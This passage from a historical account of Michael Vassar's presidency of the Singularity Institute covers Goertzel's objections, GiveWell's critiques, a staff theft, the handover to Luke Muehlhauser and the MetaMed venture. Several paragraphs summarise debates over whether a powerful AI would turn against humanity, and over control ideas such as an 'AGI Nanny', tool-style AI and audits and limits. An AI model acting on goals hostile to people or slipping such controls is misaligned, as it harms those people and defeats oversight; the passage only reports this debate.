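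As president, Vassar tried to make better reasoning part of SIAI's work. In the February 2009 post announcing his plans, published by MIRI, he defended "indirect, meta-level contributions" such as the forecasting tool and suggested later research on the biases that affect how people think about AI. In the *October 21, 2009 Episode* of his podcast The Future And You, Cobb (2009) interviewed Vassar about the Summit, and the topics included the limits of human reasoning.

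On 7 December 2010, Vassar gave a talk to potential donors in San Francisco. The description of the video in Breakthrough Philanthropy presents SIAI as an institute "inspired by the science of human fallibility" that corrects biases in futurism and philanthropy. Vassar's main example was nutrition, which he thought had only the surface features of a science. He said SIAI would spend the next few years finding and hiring scientists who reliably thought in the right way. He thought about a dozen senior scientists for the summers and a dozen junior ones, mostly full-time, would be plenty to lay the foundations of a real science of nutrition. He argued that physics had needed fewer, and that its founders were amateurs working in their spare time.

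Nutrition was more than an illustration in the video, though some supporters who watched it weren't sure. Two months later, SIAI's staff described Vassar's Persistent Problems Group to GiveWell (2011) as a way to show that there is such a thing as "skill at making sense of the world".

This belief helps explain why an institute worried about AI spent so much effort on teaching people to think. Yudkowsky shared it and had started Less Wrong for much the same reason, so Vassar doesn't deserve sole credit or blame for it. The plan's obvious weakness was that a donor who accepted the four premises, and thought AGI might arrive soon, would have wanted the money spent on giving a machine the right goals.

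### Goertzel's objection and the replies

Goertzel's essay of October 2010 was the most serious criticism of SIAI's case during Vassar's presidency. Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself and agreed with SIAI that it could wipe out humanity, but he thought SIAI needed to show that this was likely and had shown only that it was possible.

Goertzel suspected, though he admitted he wasn't certain, that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would discourage a machine from crushing other minds. Muehlhauser took this up in January, just after he had succeeded Vassar. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel gives the example of an AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He calls this a stupid goal, "somehow out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answers that it is stupid only by Goertzel's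 own goals. Both men define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are, so a brilliant machine could have this one. This shows that such a mind is possible, but not that people are likely to build one, which was Goertzel's question.

Goertzel also denied that human values are so fragile that an AI that started with roughly human values would soon lose them. Vassar had not claimed this. He had told the podcast hosts a year earlier that an AI's goals would not change, and he worried about choosing the wrong ones at the start. A reader made the same correction in *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a Less Wrong discussion of the essay, writing that the hard part is putting human values into the machine at all.

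The third premise came up in the same discussion. One reader argued that an AI would gain by keeping people alive and trading with them, just as a country that is better at making everything still gains from trade with its neighbours. Others replied that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but a powerful AI could instead turn them into something more useful to it. Countries seldom have that option, so the comparison fails if the AI is strong enough.

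Vassar's fourth premise depends on how suddenly the AI becomes strong, so Goertzel's expectation of gradual progress matters most here. Goertzel thought that once people had learned enough from weak systems, they might build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and stop dangerous technology. SIAI's Michael Anissimov challenged Goertzel's confidence that he could design one that worked, in an interview posted to Less Wrong as *ben goertzel interviews michael anissimov*. A reader of the essay compared AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in the parts nobody has tested, and argued that a self-improving AGI might have such a bug in the part that keeps it from killing people. Another reader proposed letting an AI design its successors but not run them until people had a proof that they were safe.

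Goertzel's last objection was to the conclusion that safety has to come first. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need an impossible amount of computing power. He suspected that any AGI practical to build would be partly unpredictable. He also argued that waiting would do harm, because AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other technologies. To those who said he was risking a holocaust, he replied that by holding AGI back on speculative grounds "you're killing my grandma". He was also sure that nobody would stop developing it. One Less Wrong reader saw this as a problem for SIAI, because a project that insists on too much rigour will lose to one with less.

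Several readers looked for a single document that set out SIAI's case but couldn't find one. The closest was Yudkowsky's 44-page chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. SIAI still had no short written version of its central argument twenty months after Vassar announced his plans.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares published a book-length version in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They keep Vassar's conclusion but change his second premise. Vassar assumed that the makers of an AI would specify its goals. Companies now train AI systems on vast amounts of data, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces drives nobody chose, much as evolution gave people a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. They conclude that even makers who knew exactly what goals they wanted could not simply put them into the machine. Soares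 is less definite about dates. He told the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that someone watching primates evolve would have found it very hard to tell when they were about to become capable of civilisation.

Vassar wanted people to build AGI with great care, whereas Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety for over a decade, wants a permanent ban. In September 2026 he told the podcast The Great Simplification that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never failed, however advanced the AI became. He considers this impossible.

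Vassar told the podcast hosts in 2009 that constraint of any kind was suicide. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the other side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They expect this to leave time for familiar safeguards, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system may do, which can keep people in control even when the system's goals are flawed.

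## Management, the handover to Luke Muehlhauser and the move to MetaMed

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell was the kind of listener Vassar hoped for, because he was willing to follow a strange argument and donors listened to him. Several donors had asked him whether SIAI deserved their money, so in 2010 he read Less Wrong and talked to Vassar. He came away taking the danger from AI seriously but did not recommend the institute. He examined it again in 2011 and 2012 and grew more critical of how it worked. Luke Muehlhauser, who was in charge by then, agreed with much of the criticism.

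### GiveWell's assessments

Karnofsky gave his first assessment of SIAI in June 2010, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". He also liked the way Vassar and others around Less Wrong thought about doing as much good as possible. But he did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for donors, and planned to attend that summer's Summit to learn more.

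He explained in the comments that the arguments he heard for charities working on existential risk bothered him because they would sound equally good whatever the charity's plans or staff. He preferred projects that were expected to produce some visible result fairly soon, because their supporters could find out if they were wrong.

Karnofsky also didn't treat the size of the stakes as decisive. Philosophers discuss the problem of weighing huge stakes against tiny probabilities as "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens some unimaginably large harm unless you hand over your wallet, and multiplying even a tiny probability by such a harm seems to imply that you should pay. Karnofsky would have paid to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but he had no figure he trusted for SIAI. Nick Beckstead, a commenter, replied that people can be unsure of an exact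 probability and still be confident that it is above some low threshold, such as one in a million. Karnofsky answered that he couldn't comfortably put SIAI's chance of success above any threshold.

SIAI did not defend the argument from tiny probabilities. When Karnofsky raised it in the February 2011 interview, the staff told him, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." Vassar also rejected it in a comment on one of Karnofsky's posts. SIAI therefore had to show that it had a reasonable chance of doing good.

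By the time of that interview, Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one, if it came first, would do immense good. He was much less sure that SIAI had the right people. He argued that if they had rare insight into AGI, they should be able to use some of it to make harmless products that others would recognise as impressive, such as better speech recognition or translation software.

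The staff answered that they had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky gave up Flare, a programming language he was designing, because he decided it was the wrong problem. They also feared that publishing useful AI techniques would help somebody else build an unsafe AGI first. That is a good reason to keep some discoveries secret, but it meant outsiders could not tell whether the institute was hiding insights or had none. The staff hoped that academic papers and Vassar's Persistent Problems Group would prove that it had them.

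Karnofsky also asked what SIAI would do with more money. Apart from Vassar's group, the staff had no immediate plans that needed it. They were thinking about better living and working space, and said a team to build Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. In January 2012 Karnofsky reported that the institute's representatives had since suggested they could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

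Karnofsky (2012) published his longest and harshest assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in May 2012, four months after Vassar had given up the title of president. He advised donors that withholding money would probably do more for SIAI's mission than giving it. Part of his case was that an AGI could work as a tool, like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. People could study the AGI's advice before acting on it. SIAI was instead preparing for an AGI that would act by itself on the right goals. Karnofsky thought this would end in disaster more than 90 percent of the time, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He had found no clear reply to the tool idea in SIAI's publications, and he counted this against its general competence because explaining AI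 risk was one of its main jobs.

Karnofsky had other reasons to doubt the institute. Its most famous supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, did not seem to agree with it. Its core staff appeared to spend more time on Less Wrong and rationality training than on the theory of Friendly AI. They also seemed to believe that they reasoned better than other people, though they had few achievements to show for it. He worried that when others rejected their arguments, people who believed this would blame poor reasoning instead of improving the arguments. Vassar's 2015 explanation of why so few people accepted the case about AI is an example of this.

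Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and commented that the complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. SIAI was already planning to move most of its rationality training into a separate organisation. Karnofsky had a good impression of the new leaders, but he thought it fair to judge the institute on its record. Vassar had been president for much of the recent period that record covered.

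### The theft

The record included the theft of $118,803, which Karnofsky compared with the year's budget of $541,080. Losing 22 percent of the budget in such a small organisation seemed to him a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

SIAI paid about $33,000 a year for an accountant who might have caught the theft. She served as chief financial officer and divided her time between SIAI and two other nonprofits. One of Vassar's colleagues, writing in the discussion under Muehlhauser's reply to Karnofsky, explained that people informally expected her to notice anything wrong and tell someone. Nobody seems to have explicitly assigned her that duty, and Willey, a new intern, found the theft instead.

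The theft must date from 2009, Vassar's first year as president, because SIAI reported the loss on its tax return for that year and Willey found it before the year ended. Muehlhauser, who did not join the institute until 2011, must be mistaken in dating it to 2010. Vassar had probably inherited the loose arrangements that made the theft possible, but he had been in charge for most of a year without tightening them.

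In December 2009 Vassar emailed supporters that SIAI had trusted someone who took advantage of it, and that the legal case limited what he could tell them. The institute pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others, according to a comment under Reinhart's article. By May 2012 it had won court judgments for the return of much of the money and was seeking the rest. Karnofsky still knew of no public account he found satisfactory.

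The board began meeting monthly in February 2010, and by 2011 its members could view the bank accounts online and were reviewing the transactions at each meeting. Muehlhauser later consolidated the accounts and had three or four people check them regularly. Most of the controls that would have caught a thief sooner were in place before Vassar left, though Willey was largely responsible for them.

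### Muehlhauser's list

Muehlhauser answered the charge of incompetence by listing what had changed since September 2011, the month SIAI hired him as a researcher and Louie Helm as director of development. These are some of the main items:

| | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | No strategic plan | A plan approved by the board |
| Donors | No database, or a very broken one | A comprehensive database |
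| Projects | Almost no detailed tracking of costs | Detailed tracking wherever possible |
| Staff | Very little direct management; no work logs | Regular meetings with Muehlhauser; shared logs |
| Accounts | Staff ignored the accountant's recommendations | Staff were working with the accountant and looking for a bookkeeper |
| Research | Very few peer-reviewed papers | More due in 2012 than in all past years combined |

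SIAI had published papers straight from a word processor, sometimes without the authors' names. When Muehlhauser became executive director and telephoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody from SIAI had ever asked for their advice.

Muehlhauser had an interest in drawing a sharp contrast, since he was answering a critic and wanted donations. But he claimed only that SIAI was reaching a "basic" level of organisation, and he was admitting faults in an institute he now ran. He also wrote that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate because "I could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty", and that others there had felt the same.

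Muehlhauser's answer on research was less consistent. In a question-and-answer video soon after his appointment, he had defended SIAI's small number of journal articles. He argued that blog posts reached more readers, and that journal articles needed dozens of hours of polishing and took four months to two years longer to publish. He also estimated that the thinking was already done for 30 to 40 unwritten papers. If he was right, SIAI under Vassar had more ideas than Karnofsky could see, but had not hired enough people who could write them up.

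Yudkowsky replied to the list that the improvements could not have happened without more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that a donor database, a strategic plan and work logs cost very little and that *Nonprofits for Dummies* recommended all of them. He added that better bookkeeping and management would have cost less than SIAI had spent on Goertzel's AGI research, or on apartments in downtown Berkeley for the later visiting fellows. Yudkowsky had read the book when he founded SIAI in 2000, as another reader pointed out, so the institute had known the advice and not followed it.

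Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it "didn't succeed in doing so either". He said donors' money had kept SIAI going long enough to find Muehlhauser and to risk paying him before anyone knew he would become its director. Yudkowsky named nobody, but he almost certainly meant to include Vassar, who had led the institute for almost three years. Vassar's best defence is that raising the money Yudkowsky credited had been his job.

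The colleague who described the accountant's role was kinder to Vassar. By this account, he relied on skills from his earlier business career and was preoccupied with the psychological barriers that kept people inside and outside SIAI from acting sensibly about existential risk. He made enough progress with outsiders to keep the institute's public image "on track", so that people such as Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter contributed to the new academic debate. The effort left him close to burnout, and he did not consider the standard advice on running nonprofits. This is the most direct testimony that Vassar helped bring Chalmers in, though the colleague credits him with the institute's reputation and does not mention an invitation.

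The same person said SIAI had tried to plan. Staff had spent between 400 and 1,800 hours on several strategy documents, but abandoned each one because it was taking too long. They were left with a shared understanding of the options that they found hard to explain to anyone else. Muehlhauser finished a plan as one of his first projects as an intern, while Vassar was still running the institute. He spent more than a hundred hours on it, working with everyone in the organisation.

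Muehlhauser credited Willey with earlier progress. Besides starting the monthly board meetings, she had begun monthly financial reports in December 2010, looked for Summit sponsors, tracked the Summit's costs and helped to cancel programmes that gave poor value. A reader who had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and two other nonprofits develop thought SIAI's history was quite normal, since such groups often take years to change from a group of enthusiasts into a professional organisation.

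Most of the gaps on the list were older than Vassar's presidency. Muehlhauser complained that the basic work had gone undone for 11 years, and Vassar was in charge for fewer than three of them. But Vassar had an MBA and had worked in business, and supervising staff and keeping track of projects are ordinary parts of a president's job. He inherited the lack of a donor database, but he can fairly be blamed for SIAI still not having a working one in the summer of 2011, when much more money was coming in.

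### The handover

Muehlhauser was living in Los Angeles when he first thought of going to SIAI, and assumed he wasn't special enough to be even an unpaid visiting fellow. Helm called him on Skype and talked him into applying. He became an intern in April 2011, a research fellow in September and executive director in November, within nine months of first contacting the institute. He had no management experience. One Less Wrong reader was impressed that SIAI would hand control to an untrained intern, and knew of only one established organisation capable of it.

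In his video, Muehlhauser explained that Vassar was starting a personalised medicine company. Vassar would remain president, because he would continue making contacts for SIAI and spreading its message, but he would no longer take a salary. Muehlhauser said that giving up the salary had been Vassar's own idea "several months ago". SIAI needed somebody to run it, and Muehlhauser was the favourite choice. A biography by Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, lists Vassar as president until January 2012, so he kept the title for about two months after he stopped running the institute.

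Neither the board nor Vassar is known to have explained why he left. His colleague's remark about burnout and Yudkowsky's about failed managers suggest that people may have been glad of a change, but neither of them wrote that anyone pushed Vassar out. The timing supports Muehlhauser's explanation. Vassar had offered to give up his pay months before the handover, and Karnofsky did not publish his harshest criticism until the following May.

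### From the Persistent Problems Group to MetaMed

Vassar had been trying to start something in medicine for some time. He had proposed the Persistent Problems Group, a panel on nutrition and similar subjects. As Murray understood it, the group would run its own experiments as well as review other people's, and its full-time scientists would not have to teach or apply for grants.

Some of SIAI's supporters were doubtful. One reader of Reinhart's article couldn't see what the project had to do with existential risk. Another asked why the group would do better than the scientists who already write survey papers. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that the project needed its own funding and might not belong to SIAI. There is no sign that the panel ever met.

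MetaMed, the company Vassar left to start, sold a similar service to individual patients. Vassar told Pogorelc, in *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*, that he got the idea while president of SIAI and working with outstanding scientists, whom he thought society underused. He did not mention the Persistent Problems Group, but both plans relied on clever people reading medical research more carefully than the medical profession did. He formally started the company in August 2012 with $500,000 from Thiel, twice what Thiel had given SIAI in the year before the GiveWell interview. Tallinn was chairman and Vassar was chief science officer. The chief executive was Zvi Mowshowitz, a competitive gamer and strategist.

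Prices began at around $5,000. A client first talked to a case manager, and MetaMed collected the client's medical records and helped work out which questions to ask. Its researchers then searched the literature, looking for signs that a study's funding had biased it or that journals had published only the favourable results. After about two weeks the client received a ten-page report to go through with a doctor. Vassar aimed the service at people who had already spent tens of thousands of dollars on treatment and were disappointed. He described MetaMed as "a company that should have been made 100 years ago" and hoped to automate some of the diagnosis later.

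MetaMed's founders thought ordinary healthcare was bad at science. According to the Less Wrong post *MetaMed*, the evidence they gave reporters included a report that scientists could not replicate 90 percent of preclinical cancer studies, the laboratory work that comes before trials on people. But this finding was also a problem for MetaMed, which had to base its own reports on published research.

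MetaMed went out of business in 2015. Sarah Constantin, a member of the founding team, blamed inexperience and a lack of focus. She wrote in *Personalized Medicine For Real* that the company tried to solve too many problems at once. It gave lifestyle advice to healthy people, matched treatments to patients' genes, looked for doctors' mistakes, tried to build software that could diagnose illness, and helped patients find experimental drugs. She came to think several of these were poor opportunities. Scientists seldom knew enough about a patient's genes to choose a better treatment, and the diagnostic software needed too much expensive human work before it could start.

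MetaMed was fairly good at finding cases in which standard treatment lagged behind the research. Constantin's best-known example is phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb they have lost. Several randomised trials had shown that an arrangement of mirrors can relieve it, but doctors did not routinely use one. Discoveries like this were hard to turn into a large business. Constantin thought MetaMed should have concentrated on rare, incurable diseases and employed many more people trained in biology and medicine. She had been so embarrassed to be an amateur that she hesitated to approach leading scientists. Vassar had hoped to show that skill at making sense of the world carries over from one subject to another, but by Constantin's account that skill did not make up for knowing too little medicine.

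The company also struggled to sell its reports. Well over a hundred people said they believed MetaMed had, or could get, information that might save their lives, but most of them did not buy a report. Those who did usually haggled for the smallest possible project. After more than forty cases, the staff realised that clients were judging the reports by whether they looked expensive, and began to put more effort into layout and into finding grey-haired doctors who spoke with authority.

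Vassar speculated that much of the economy had changed in the same way and now sold symbols of products instead of the products. Constantin's experience suggests a simpler explanation for MetaMed's trouble. She never saw doctors give an obviously wrong treatment, except when a patient had run short of money and moved to worse care. If ordinary doctors were usually about right, many people were sensible to decline a $5,000 second opinion.
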